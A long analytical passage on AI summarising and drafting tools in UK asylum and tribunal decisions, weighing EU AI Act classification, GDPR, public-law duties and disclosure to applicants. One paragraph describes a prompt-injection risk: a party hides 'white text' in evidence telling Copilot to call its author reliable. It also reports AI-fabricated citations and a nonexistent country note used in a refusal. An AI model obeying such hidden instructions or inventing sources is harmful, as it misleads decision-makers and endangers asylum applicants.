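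The published guidance gives judges little help with these uses. The April 2025 edition from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary had a section on Copilot Chat, but the October edition that replaced it does not mention Copilot. It lists summarising as a potentially useful task, as long as the judge takes care that the summary is accurate. It advises against using AI for legal analysis because current public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". This is a poor reason for a lasting rule, because chatbots are improving and judges are more likely to adopt analysis that convinces them.

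Some judicial uses of AI raise few concerns. Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* reports that Judge McNall disclosed his use of AI in a decision, although judges generally have no duty to describe their preparatory work. Asylum judges usually have to judge someone's honesty or credibility, but McNall was deciding a procedural application in a tax case on the papers and noted that he did not have to.

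The Open Rights Group's lawyers accept that a summary of long correspondence could help a judge manage a case, partly because the parties can correct a misunderstanding at the hearing. An official who decides after the interview holds no such hearing. Even at a hearing, the parties can correct only what they know about. If Copilot leaves Selam's neighbour out of the outline, Selam's lawyer will not find out unless the judge says something that reveals it.

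### Whether listing the issues is already analysis

Listing the disputed issues is sometimes only clerical work. 4KBW's *New Practice Direction focuses on identifying issues early and procedural rigour* (2024) explains that, since November 2024, the First-tier Tribunal's immigration chamber has required the parties to identify and agree the main issues in dispute. If both sides have signed a list of issues and Copilot copies it into a template, Copilot has not analysed the case.

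It is different if Copilot works out the issues from the evidence. Take these three possible issues in DS's appeal:

- whether the Taliban killed his uncle and tried to recruit him
- whether the different ages he gave damage his credibility
- whether his mental health explains the lack of detail in his account

A list with the first two issues gives the judge a reason for disbelief, while a list with the first and third gives a reason for caution about disbelief. Both are accurate but incomplete, and neither contains a finding. But whoever chooses between them has begun to decide which evidence matters, which is part of the analysis. This is most likely to happen when an appellant has no lawyer and cannot be expected to produce a good list. A judge in a refugee appeal may also have to consider an obvious point in the appellant's favour that neither side has raised, which a list of the disputed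 issues would omit.

Templates can build a legal error into a decision in the same way. A template with a single section for "findings of fact", followed by the refugee and human rights conclusions, would make it easy to carry findings from one standard of proof to the other, as the first judge did in DS's case. A better template would set out the five questions in section 32 separately and have the judge return to the facts for the human rights claim. Specialist judges could write it once, without AI, and use it in every appeal.

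Eastern Eye also reports that Lord Justice Dingemans, the senior president of tribunals, described in a training video how judges could generate "summaries of findings" on matters such as the background, witness statements and arguments. He presumably meant summaries of what the documents contain, since a judge has made no findings before the hearing. The wording still matters, because a judge can easily carry a sentence under the heading "Findings" over into the final decision.

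Copilot could also follow an instruction that a party has hidden in the evidence. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary warns judges about "white text", which a computer can read but a person cannot see on the page. For example, a document might contain a hidden instruction to describe its author as reliable. The judge might still notice that the summary praises the author for no apparent reason.

### Checking a draft instead of producing one

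A check for omissions comes after the judge has drafted the reasons, so it influences them less than an outline does. The flag "The draft does not mention the medical report at page 84" meets all three conditions for a provisional output. It points to a page, the judge can ignore it without leaving a gap in the reasons, and it leaves the judge to decide how much weight to give the report.

The tool should compare the draft with the original documents. Eastern Eye writes that judges can review decisions against "evidence and submission summaries", which may mean that the tool compares the draft with summaries of the evidence. If an earlier summary left out the medical report, a check against that summary would miss it too, and the judge would be falsely reassured that the decision was complete.

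A judge could also respond badly to a correct flag by adding "I have considered the medical report" and changing nothing else. The decision would then suggest that the judge had dealt with the report, making it harder for an appeal court to see that they had not. If the report bears on credibility, *Mibanga* requires the judge to reconsider the credibility finding with the report in view, rather than just add a paragraph at the end. The judge may then have to change the outcome.

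Asylum officials could use the same kind of check before they send a letter. It would suit them better than a drafting tool because they would have to write the reasons first.

### Officials using chatbots without approval

Tuckett's inspectors found that officials had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately, but he does not say how many decision letters or interviews were affected or what the officials asked the chatbots to do.

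His survey does not answer that question. Of the 252 decision-makers who replied, 38 (15 per cent) said they had used "other AI tools" in the decision-making or interview process, but Tuckett does not name the tools or describe the tasks. The figure is not a rate of misuse, because some of the 38 may have drafted refusals with ChatGPT, while others may have used a translation tool or counted a work email that Copilot had tidied up. It could also understate use, since officials may hesitate to admit to inspectors that they broke a rule.

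The survey figures imply that most of the 38 (between 23 and 29) had also used the approved tools, ACS or APS. Neither tool is meant to draft letters, which many officials find hard to write. In the same survey, 152 of the 252 (60 per cent) disagreed that their training had equipped them to write refusals effectively. The Home Office also recruited more than 800 decision-makers in 2023 without testing them for the skills the job requires, and Tuckett found that some lacked expertise in analysing evidence or in writing. These officials will not learn to write reasons from a ban on chatbots, and those who struggle most have the strongest motive to break it.

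Using ChatGPT also risks breaching confidentiality. In *Munir*, the adviser who had cited the non-existent case admitted uploading Home Office decision letters to ChatGPT to summarise them for clients. The Upper Tribunal said that putting them into an "open source" tool like ChatGPT places them in the public domain, breaches client confidentiality and waives legal privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer private. It recommended closed tools such as Copilot for summarising. The tribunal decided the case in November 2025, and the Law Gazette gives 19 February 2026 as the decision's publication date.

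The tribunal used "open source" in an unusual sense. The term normally describes software whose code anyone may inspect and reuse, which ChatGPT is not. Confidentiality depends on who receives the text and what they may do with it. An open-source model running on the Home Office's own computers might send no text outside the department.

The ruling's legal effect is also limited. Osborne Clarke's *AI tools and privilege in the UK* (2026) points out that nobody asked the tribunal to decide whether any particular document had lost its privilege, and that its views do not bind the High Court. The High Court might distinguish typing something into a chatbot from publishing it on the internet, particularly if the user can control what the company does with the text. Under the judiciary's stricter guidance, judges should assume that they are disclosing whatever they enter into a public chatbot,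 even with the chat history turned off.

The tribunal was addressing lawyers and advisers, not Home Office officials. Its remarks on privilege are of little relevance to an interview transcript, which is not a communication between a lawyer and a client. Its warning about confidentiality applies at least as strongly, because a transcript may name relatives who still live near the people the applicant fears. Using a secure version of Copilot reduces this risk, but its summary can still be wrong.

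## When the law treats assistance as part of the decision

The law can regulate an AI tool even when the official's written reasons do not draw on its output. The European Union's 2024 AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, before anyone has used it on a real claim. Data protection law and judicial review depend more on what the official does with the output. The AI Act does not bind the UK Home Office, but it is the most detailed attempt so far to distinguish tools that only prepare an asylum decision from tools that influence it.

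### The asylum entry and its exemption

Annex III of the Act lists the uses of AI that count as high-risk. Point 7(c) covers systems intended to help public authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, "including related assessments of the reliability of evidence" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex III*). An authority may use a high-risk system, but the provider must manage its risks, test its accuracy, document it and design it so that people can oversee it.

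Because the entry covers systems that "assist", an authority cannot avoid it by leaving the final decision to an official. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not by itself affect whether a listed use is high-risk. The Commission treats human oversight as a duty that comes with a high-risk system.

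There is an exemption in Article 6(3), which the European Commission's *Article 6* reproduces. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. This applies to a system that does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed assessment unless a person properly reviews it
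- performs a task preparatory to an assessment

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or behaviour. Just sorting people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling.

The provider decides whether its system is exempt and must document why. An asylum authority that develops a tool for its own use is normally the provider, so it would make this assessment itself.

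Article 6 required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft in May and took comments until 23 June. The law firm Gowling WLG (2026) notes that even the final guidelines will not be binding. They are still the best available evidence of how the Commission would classify asylum tools.

### Five outputs under the draft guidelines

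The classifications below apply the draft to outputs discussed earlier. No court has ruled on any of them.

| Output | Probable classification | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Exempt if it uses fixed categories, ranks nothing and omits nothing | Whether topic headings within a transcript are as neutral as a folder called "medical records" |
| Interview summary | Exempt if it is neutral and suggests no outcome or next step | Whether selecting facts is compatible with neutrality, and whether fabrications end the exemption |
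| Country search | Exempt if it finds general material without evaluating the claim | How to treat ranked results and generated answers to questions about one applicant |
| Inconsistency flag | Exempt if it marks only verbatim differences; high-risk if it identifies discrepancies relevant to substance or credibility | Whether matching dates across calendars already goes too far |
| Credibility score | High-risk, with no exemption | Whether an authority could lawfully use it at all |

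The summary is the hardest case. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* lists "neutral summaries for the file" among its examples of exempt preparatory tasks. A summary loses the exemption if it adds something the applicant did not say, assesses credibility or links the statements to the legal framework. For example, a tool that assigned each event to a Convention ground would not be exempt.

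It is unclear how the Act classifies a tool that does one of these things by mistake. If a summary changes "men in uniform" to "police", it introduces something the applicant did not say. On a literal reading, a tool that regularly did this would be high-risk. But classification depends on the intended purpose, and nobody intends a fabrication, so the provider could argue that the tool is exempt and merely defective. That argument fits the structure of the Act better than the literal reading does. Unfortunately, it would also exempt the provider from the Act's accuracy requirements for a tool whose main weakness is inaccuracy.

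The Commission's examples of selection are also hard to reconcile. In its view, a system that labels material "useful" or "less useful" does not perform a narrow procedural task, because the label affects the assessment. But a summary that reduces 50 pages to one sorts the material in much the same way, without showing the labels. In another example, the Commission describes an acceptable summary as "non-prioritised", which is difficult to achieve when most of the interview must be left out.

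The rules for flags are stricter. A tool may highlight verbatim differences between statements, but it loses the exemption if it recommends follow-up questions or labels a difference as a credibility concern. Software that only marks Selam's dates, "12/03/2013" and "21 November 2020", as different text is probably exempt. Software that also converts the first date from the Ethiopian calendar and suggests an open question is probably high-risk, even though it is far less likely to mislead the official.

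The legal line therefore differs from the one between provisional and decisive outputs. A free-form summary without references may be exempt even though it doesn't meet the conditions for a provisional output. A flag with a neutral question meets those conditions but may still be high-risk. Treating the flag as high-risk makes some sense, because high-risk tools must be tested, and a comparison tool needs testing if most of its flags could be false. The exemption for summaries is easier to criticise, because they need testing too.

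A tool that searches country information may be exempt or high-risk, depending on what it produces. The Act's recital 53 lists indexing and searching as preparatory tasks, and the Commission would exempt a tool that supplies general legal references without analysing the case. However, its draft also treats earlier steps as high-risk if they analyse country information relevant to the decision. A list of passages about journalists would probably be exempt even if the software ranked them by similarity, since every search needs some order. A generated answer that a particular applicant would be safe in the capital would be high-risk because it evaluates the claim.

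A credibility score is the clearest case because it evaluates a person's reliability and so normally involves profiling. The Commission also treats software as high-risk when it infers an applicant's region of origin from recorded speech and an authority uses the result in its reasoning. Germany's dialect recognition system appears to fit that description.

An authority cannot avoid these rules by dividing one assistant into harmless parts. If an exempt summary feeds a module that flags credibility problems, and their joint output influences the decision, the Commission would classify the combination as high-risk. The Home Office would face this question if the UK were in the EU. In November 2025, Norris told Parliament that it was also working on an "asylum letter writing assistant for caseworkers". Such a tool might be exempt if it only inserted an address and standard paragraphs, but would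 not be if it used interview summaries to write the reasons for the decision.

### What human oversight requires

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system supplies information or recommendations for a human decision. Under Article 26, the authority using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

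The power to disregard the output is similar to the condition that an official can discard a provisional output. An official with five minutes to decide a case could not really use that power, even if the screen had an "ignore" button. Article 26's reference to authority and support should therefore include enough time to read the evidence, though the Act sets no minimum.

Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard, because an official who knows about it may still have no way of noticing that a summary left out a hospital letter. The experiments described earlier support task-specific training and access to the exact evidence more than they support a warning. An authority could add both under Article 14, but the article does not prescribe an order of reading or require planted-error tests. None of these oversight duties applies to a summary that the provider has validly classified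 as exempt.

### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date for Annex III systems, including asylum tools, to 2 December 2027. The legislators said they did this because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready on time.

If an authority puts a high-risk system into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk requirements apply only if the system's design changes significantly from that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An authority that introduced a flagging tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without meeting the requirements. Replacing the tool's language model might count as a significant change, and because developers retire old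 models every few years, disputes over this could become common.

Until then, EU authorities must still comply with several other rules. The Act's original prohibitions, including bans on some kinds of social scoring, have applied since February 2025. They do not ban every credibility tool, and the Commission says software that analyses facial movements or vocal stress is not prohibited merely because it misreads people.

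Authorities must also take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. The 2026 amendment weakened this duty, which used to require them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as far as they could. Under the amended duty, they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

The more important protections come from outside the AI Act and do not depend on its timetable. The EU's Asylum Procedures Regulation has applied since 12 June 2026, and authorities must also respect the Refugee Convention, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and data protection law. These protections also include the rule in *F* against basing a decision solely on an expert's conclusions.

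### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, for example where a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. An asylum refusal has legal effects, but an authority would normally argue that Article 22 does not apply because an official makes the decision.

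*SCHUFA Holding* (2023), case C-634/21 at the Court of Justice, made that answer less secure. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held and how it had reached its score. It gave her only general information and called the details a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that its customers made the decisions.

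The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led the lender to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because only the agency knew how it was calculated.

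A credibility score could easily fall under this ruling. If officials refused nearly everyone who scored below 0.4, the score would count as the decision under Article 22, even if every letter carried an official's name.

As worded, *SCHUFA* probably does not cover a neutral summary without a score, even if the official relied on it too much. First, the Court was considering a probability about a person, which is a form of profiling, whereas a neutral summary makes no prediction. Second, a score points towards an outcome, but the statement that a man was detained for "three days, maybe four" does not. An official who relies on that statement still has to decide whether to believe him and whether he is at risk.

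A law that treats assistance as part of the decision might cover a summary that contains a verdict. Suppose that officials refuse 96 per cent of claims when the summary states "The account contains significant inconsistencies" and 40 per cent when it does not. The gap could mean that officials rely heavily on the summary, or that the sentence and the refusals both result from real contradictions in the accounts. A court would learn more from cases in which the sentence was wrong. If officials refused most of those as well, it would be hard to argue that the summary only assisted them.

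The reasoning about gaps in protection could support a wider reading, since an official cannot explain why a language model left something out. But the official can check the transcript for what is missing, whereas the lender could not recalculate the score. The GDPR's accuracy principle fits faulty summaries better because it requires an authority to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data, whoever made the decision. The lawyers who advised Open Rights Group believe inaccurate ACS summaries would breach the equivalent British rule.

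### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

British courts may take *SCHUFA* into account but are not bound by it, because the Court of Justice decided it after the UK had left the EU. Under Britain's own test, in section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

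The word "meaningful" excludes an official who only clicks "approve", but the Act does not specify how long the official must spend, whether they must read the source material or how often they should disagree with the software. Ministers can specify by regulation that particular arrangements do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

An official who reads a summary, weighs the evidence and writes a decision almost certainly has a meaningful role in it, even if the summary omitted something. That would be less clear if software drafted a refusal and the official signed it after two minutes. Evidence that the official opened the transcript and could explain the finding would be more useful than a count of the official's disagreements with the software. The count would not settle the matter, since an official can agree with the software without deferring to it.

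The 2025 Act relaxes the restrictions on solely automated decisions for many uses, as long as the organisation provides safeguards. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that rely on sensitive data such as religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation. Refugee claims ordinarily involve such data, so the Home Office would find it hard to automate refusals under the relaxed rules. The limits do little about summaries, however, because they depend on who took the decision, and an official can be fully involved in a decision based on incomplete evidence.

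### Canada's wider definition and narrower review

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds most federal departments, defines an automated decision system more broadly, as technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". This definition can cover a tool even when a human makes the decision, although a department can still deny that the tool assists anyone's judgement. A department must assess the impact of such a system before using it and assign it to one of four levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

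Chinook shows how that dispute arises. Canadian immigration officers use this spreadsheet-based software to process visa and permit applications. It displays information from many files in rows, so officers need not open each one in the main casework system, and it helps generate notes. The immigration department maintains that Chinook uses no AI and makes no decisions. Even so, displaying an applicant's age and savings but not an employer's letter can influence what an officer considers, just as a summary can.

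In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an Iranian applicant challenged the refusal of a work permit, partly because of the immigration department's use of Chinook software. The Federal Court dismissed the challenge. It accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, a description the department would dispute, but found that an officer had made the decision. The court said it had to judge whether the decision was reasonable on the record, whether or not AI was used, and that any other approach would "elevate process over substance".

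The ruling concerned a work permit, and its approach may not transfer fully to refugee claims, where mistakes have graver consequences. One advantage of the approach is that a court can quash a bad decision without determining how the software works. But like the deletion test, it focuses on the reasons, so it can miss a document that the officer never saw.

### Whether filtering is deciding

The Home Office and its critics disagree about what counts as a human decision. Norris told Parliament that ACS and APS "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process". On this reading, deciding means weighing the evidence and reaching a conclusion. Officials use the tools before that point, still follow every stage of the old procedure, and can ignore the output.

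Open Rights Group's lawyers reply that the tools "funnel, filter and regurgitate" the facts that the official has a legal duty to consider. If an official reads only a summary, and it leaves out a rape that the applicant mentioned once, that fact will play no part in the decision, and the official will not know it was left out. The lawyers therefore see a risk that the summaries become part of the decision.

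The Home Office is right that supplying a summary does not automatically replace an official's judgement. But Norris's "cannot" is too strong, because whether a tool replaces reading the transcript depends on how officials use it. The lawyers' claim is easier to defend because it applies only to officials who rely on the output at the expense of the source material, though nobody knows how many do.

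Courts faced a similar problem before language models existed. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), an Australian minister approved a land grant on the basis of a departmental briefing that left out a mining company's submissions about a uranium deposit the grant would affect. Australia's High Court held that the minister had failed to consider something the law required him to. It did not need to find that the civil servants who wrote the briefing had made the decision. The English Court of Appeal drew on that reasoning in a 2005 case about what ministers need to know.

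The same approach would resolve much of the dispute over ACS. A court can accept that the official made the decision and still find it unlawful because the official missed a material fact, so it need not ask whether software decided anything. If the official read about the rape in the transcript and gave it proper weight, the gap in the summary makes no difference. A minister can often rely on a briefing that leaves out minor matters, but an asylum official has to examine the evidence closely, so fewer omissions are harmless.

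A summary can also cause an error of fact. In *E v Home Secretary* (2004), an asylum case, the Court of Appeal held that a mistake about an established fact can make a decision unlawful if it was not the applicant's fault and played a material part in the reasoning. It is easy to check that the man in the cellar said "three days, maybe four", even though it may be impossible to establish whether he was really detained for four days. A refusal that rested on his having said "four days" would therefore be open to challenge.

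The lawyers add a duty that applies to the ministry as well as the individual official. Under the *Tameside* principle, from a 1976 House of Lords case about schools, a public authority must take reasonable steps to obtain the information it needs to answer the question before it. The lawyers argue that the Home Office has a heightened duty to assess and monitor the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions, the risk of discrimination and the alternatives. The Home Office can point to its pilots and later checks. Courts usually give authorities considerable freedom to decide how much inquiry is enough, so a small pilot is not necessarily unlawful, but ignoring a high failure rate in later checks would be harder to defend.

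These public law arguments matter most to applicants who cannot appeal. Most people refused asylum in Britain can take their claim to a judge, who considers the evidence afresh and can correct an official's omission without deciding what caused it. The judge may still miss an omitted fact if the applicant has no lawyer or the lawyer does not raise it. An applicant would need to see the summary to prove that it caused the error. Without it, the applicant can show only that the refusal letter leaves out something in the transcript.

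## Telling applicants about AI use and letting them correct errors

Applicants know best what they said in their interviews, but they cannot check an ACS summary against what they said because the Home Office does not show them the summary or tell them it exists. Critics usually call this a lack of transparency, but transparency covers four separate duties.

| Duty | What it can catch | What it cannot catch |
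|---|---|---|
| Say that AI was used | Nothing directly, though the applicant can then ask for the output | Any particular error |
| Show the output | Misstatements and omissions that the applicant recognises | Errors about things the applicant does not know, such as a missing country report |
| Put adverse points to the applicant before deciding | False contradictions and wrong country evidence that the official means to rely on | Anything the official has not noticed |
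| Explain the AI's role afterwards | Reliance on a faulty output, in time for an appeal | The wrong refusal, which the official has already issued |

If the Home Office told the man in the cellar only that a program had summarised his interview, he would not learn that the summary reads "four days". If he saw the summary, he could correct it. If the official instead asked why he later wrote "three days", he could explain that he had no daylight to count by. But if the summary also left out a beating, the official would have no adverse point to raise, and nobody would notice the omission unless someone compared the summary with the transcript or the man compared it with his own memory.

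The Home Office accepts only one of the four duties, the duty to put adverse points to the applicant, which is in its interview guidance. The case of a Moroccan woman who had fled a forced child marriage and extreme violence shows what can happen when an applicant first learns of an adverse point from the refusal letter. According to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited*, the Home Office refused her claim because of a July 2021 country note, which supposedly showed that Morocco protected women in her position. Neither an Upper Tribunal judge nor the Home Office's country team could find the note. The judge concluded that it had apparently never existed, and suggested that the letter had features of AI-generated text. Human Trafficking Search's *UK Home Office used “AI-hallucinated” evidence to deny asylum* reports that the judge in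 her first appeal had also relied on the note.

If the official had tried to send the note to the applicant's lawyer before refusing the claim, the official would have discovered that it did not exist. A notice that AI had been used might have made the lawyer suspicious, but a refusal cannot stand on a nonexistent document, whoever invented it.

### Why the Home Office does not tell applicants

The Home Office said it had not told interviewees about ACS during the pilot and would not tell applicants after the rollout, because the summary is "an additional aide" and the official must still review the full transcript. The Open Rights Group's lawyers quote this explanation from the ministry's reply to a freedom of information request. In April 2026, Norris said the ministry releases no details of its processes or tools to claimants, and that AI had not changed this. He repeated the same sentence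 when an MP asked separately whether people would be told if ACS or APS was used in their case. His successor, Anna Turley, wrote in August that claimants "are not specifically told", as Illingworth reports. In October, the Open Rights Group found that this was still the case.

There are some reasons for the policy. Officials have long made notes and asked colleagues for advice without sharing either with the applicant, and few applicants would benefit from a list of the software an official uses. A wrong summary may also do no harm if the official reads the transcript carefully.

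However, the applicant cannot check that the official did. According to Illingworth, the monthly quality check covers whether officials read all the evidence, but not the summary itself. An official's own notes also differ from an ACS summary because their author has read or heard the interview and can explain the notes.

In October 2026, a Home Office spokesperson said that the tools only help officials in "navigating interview records and policy information", according to WIRED, as cited by Bot Mutiny. That description does not fit the pilot version of ACS, because it gave no references to the transcript.

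In the question that led to Norris's first answer, the MP also asked how the Home Office deals with errors. Norris mentioned existing quality control, data capture and feedback, none of which involves the applicant. Applicants can correct the interview record, but not the summary made from it.

### The March 2026 legal opinion

Three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, wrote the opinion for the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions. It is not a judgment, and no court has heard the Home Office's answer to it. One summary, *Home Office use of AI in asylum decision-making*, from Jackson's chambers, Doughty Street, refers to a "significant risk" that the use of the tools is unlawful. Another, Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*, is more definite. The opinion itself uses the stronger wording,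 "likely to be unlawful", about the failure to inform applicants.

Its main argument is about fairness. The lawyers believe that the common law entitles applicants to know that AI is being used and how, and to receive the output, because a mistaken refusal can send someone back to persecution. They consider the argument strongest for ACS, since the applicant supplied the information and is well placed to correct it. In support, they cite the AI Playbook, the government's guidance for departments that use AI, which says that people must know an AI system is present to be able to contest it. They do not think the Playbook as a whole is legally binding. Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office has confirmed that it did not follow the Playbook's principles and, in explaining why, mentioned the pilots.

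The lawyers cite *Eisai* (2008), among other precedents. In that case, a drug company wanted to test the spreadsheet that England's health advisory body had used to judge whether an Alzheimer's drug was worth its cost. The Court of Appeal held that fairness required giving the company a working copy, not just a read-only one. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because the advisory body openly relied on its spreadsheet, whereas the Home Office says its officials rely on the transcript. A court might therefore order disclosure where the summary had visibly affected the reasons for a decision, without accepting that every applicant is entitled to a copy.

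The lawyers list the UK GDPR duties to process personal data transparently, keep it accurate, explain why it is processed, give people access to it and correct mistakes. They conclude that the Home Office breaches these duties if ACS produces inaccurate summaries, or if applicants are not told about the tool or cannot see and correct its output. An exemption applies where using these rights would be likely to prejudice immigration control, but the lawyers cannot see how correcting a summary would do so.

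The argument for rights to access and correction seems stronger than the argument for automatic notice. In *YS and Others* (2014), which concerned Dutch residence applications, the Court of Justice held that facts about an applicant in an official's internal memo were personal data, though the legal analysis in the memo was not. An ACS summary consists almost entirely of such facts. British law also defines inaccurate data as incorrect or misleading on a matter of fact, so a summary that misleads by omission could qualify. The duty to explain the purpose of processing supports automatic notice less clearly, because it does not obviously require an authority to name each tool, and the Home Office could say that a general privacy notice is enough. But the right to request a summary is of little use to applicants who do not know that one exists.

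Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights supports disclosure only indirectly and does not by itself give applicants a right to see the AI output. Before removing someone, a state must independently and rigorously assess the risk that they would face torture or inhuman or degrading treatment. The lawyers accept that an official may use AI as an aid under proper safeguards, but argue that the assessment would probably not be rigorous enough if the tools created a risk of inaccurate information or overlooked facts and nothing adequately reduced that risk. Showing applicants the summary would reduce it, but so would a reliable check by someone else or a robust appeal.

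The Open Rights Group said the opinion opened the way for applicants to bring legal challenges. As of late October 2026, there were no public reports of a court ruling on the disclosure of ACS or APS output, or of a claim seeking one.

### What remains unpublished

The Home Office has released little more since the lawyers wrote their opinion.

| Material | Earlier position | Position in October 2026 |
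|---|---|---|
| The ACS prompt | Refused in 2025 | Still withheld |
| Data protection assessments | Refused in July 2025 | Released with redactions |
| Equality assessments | Refused in July 2025; update promised in April 2026 for when both tools were in operation | Unpublished |
| Entries in the algorithmic transparency register | None | None |

The register is a public list in which government departments describe the algorithmic tools they use. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* says that the Home Office is not listing ACS and APS. Illingworth quotes the Home Office's explanation that records "are being completed retrospectively" because development began before registration became mandatory. The two accounts are compatible, since a record in preparation is not yet listed. The courts service, the prosecution service and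 the schools inspectorate have all registered summarising tools, so such tools are not too minor to register.

In June 2026 the Information Commissioner allowed the Home Office to withhold material about its evaluation of the pilots. That decision does not settle whether the Home Office could refuse a new request now that both tools are in use, because one of the exemptions the Commissioner accepted, for the formulation of government policy, involves weighing the public interest, normally as it stood at the time of the refusal. The decision also does not directly affect applicants who want their own summaries, since the right to one's own data comes from data protection law.

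If the prompt were published, a lawyer could see whether it tells ACS to list exact dates, and an equality assessment might show whether ACS works less well for some groups. Neither would reveal that a particular summary says "four days". But applicants who each see only their own summary cannot tell whether the tool makes the same mistake for everyone. The need for outside scrutiny of APS has grown. In April, Norris told Parliament that experts were still testing it, but in August Turley confirmed that the testing had stopped, according to Electronic Immigration Network.

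### The right to be heard in EU law

EU law gives asylum applicants stronger procedural rights, though these rights do not clearly include seeing an AI summary. The leading case on the right to be heard is *M.M.* (C-277/11, 2012). Ireland had refused a Rwandan man refugee status. In a separate procedure, it then refused him subsidiary protection, which covers people who face serious harm but are not refugees. He argued that the authority should have sent him its provisional reasons before the second refusal so that he could respond.

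The Court of Justice rejected that argument, holding that an authority's duty to cooperate with the applicant does not require it to disclose a proposed refusal and the reasons for it. But the Court also held that applicants must be able to make their views known effectively before an adverse decision, and that the authority must pay due attention to what they say. Ireland could not skip this in the second procedure just because it had heard the man in the first.

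An authority could cite *M.M.* to resist disclosing a summary, because a summary is less than a set of draft reasons. An applicant could reply that the authority has not paid due attention if the official read a summary instead of the interview transcript. But that reply concerns whether the official read the transcript, so its success would not depend on whether the applicant had seen the summary.

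The Asylum Procedures Regulation, which has applied since June 2026, requires authorities to record interviews and, before deciding, to let applicants comment on mistranslations, misunderstandings and factual mistakes in the report or transcript. If an authority used AI to write the official report of the interview, this right would cover the AI's text. It does not clearly cover an internal summary of a transcript that the applicant has already checked.

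The regulation also gives the applicant's lawyer access to the information in the file on which the authority has based, or will base, its decision, subject to exceptions such as national security. An authority could leave summaries out of this disclosure by saying that officials never base decisions on them. After a refusal, the applicant has a right to an effective remedy, including a court's full and up-to-date examination of the facts and the law. The court can correct a summary's omission by reading the transcript, but it can examine the summary's role in the decision only if the authority has kept the summary.

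### The right to an explanation

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) is the main EU judgment on how to explain an automated decision. A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check. She asked the credit agency how it had reached that result.

The Court of Justice held that the agency must explain, clearly and concisely, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information to the regulator or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

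If this judgment applied to an asylum authority's credibility score, officials would have to explain which statements had lowered the score, and a blanket claim of secrecy would fail. But the right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions, which under *SCHUFA* can include a score on which others draw strongly. A neutral interview summary probably falls outside it. If the judgment did apply to a language model, the authority would find it hard to withhold the prompt completely, since the prompt is part of the procedure it actually applied.

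The AI Act goes further because it also covers AI that assists with decisions. Under Article 26, authorities that use a high-risk system to help decide about people must tell those people. Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the authority based the decision on the system's output and the person considers that the decision harms their fundamental rights. The high-risk rules start in December 2027. Even then, neither right would apply to a summary tool that its provider had validly classified as exempt.

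Applicants in the EU may therefore be no better informed about an ordinary interview summary than applicants in Britain. The EU's public database will not help them much either, because authorities register high-risk asylum systems in a section closed to the public.

### From notice to appeal

An authority could disclose summaries without designing a new asylum procedure. The proposal below, which uses the man in the cellar as its example, combines what the Open Rights Group's lawyers recommend with existing practice on correcting transcripts. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

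Before the interview, the authority gives him a notice in a language he understands. The interpreter also reads it aloud, in case he cannot read. It might say:

> A computer program will write a short summary of your interview. The person who decides your claim must also read the full record. We will send you the summary and the full record. If the summary is wrong or leaves out something important, you can tell us before we decide.

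As soon as the transcript is ready, the authority generates the summary and sends both to the applicant together. Each statement in the summary has the number of the answer it is based on, so the applicant or his lawyer can find answer 47 without searching 50 pages. The authority should ask the applicant how he can receive the documents safely, because a one-page account of his sexual orientation or rape could endanger him if he shares a room and a letterbox.

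He then has a fixed period in which to respond, with an interpreter and legal help. Officials need to distinguish three kinds of response:

- If the summary differs from the transcript, the authority corrects the summary. This has no bearing on his credibility, because he did not write it.
- If the transcript differs from what he said, the authority checks the recording.
- If he wants to add to or change his account, his response is new evidence, which the official weighs with the rest.

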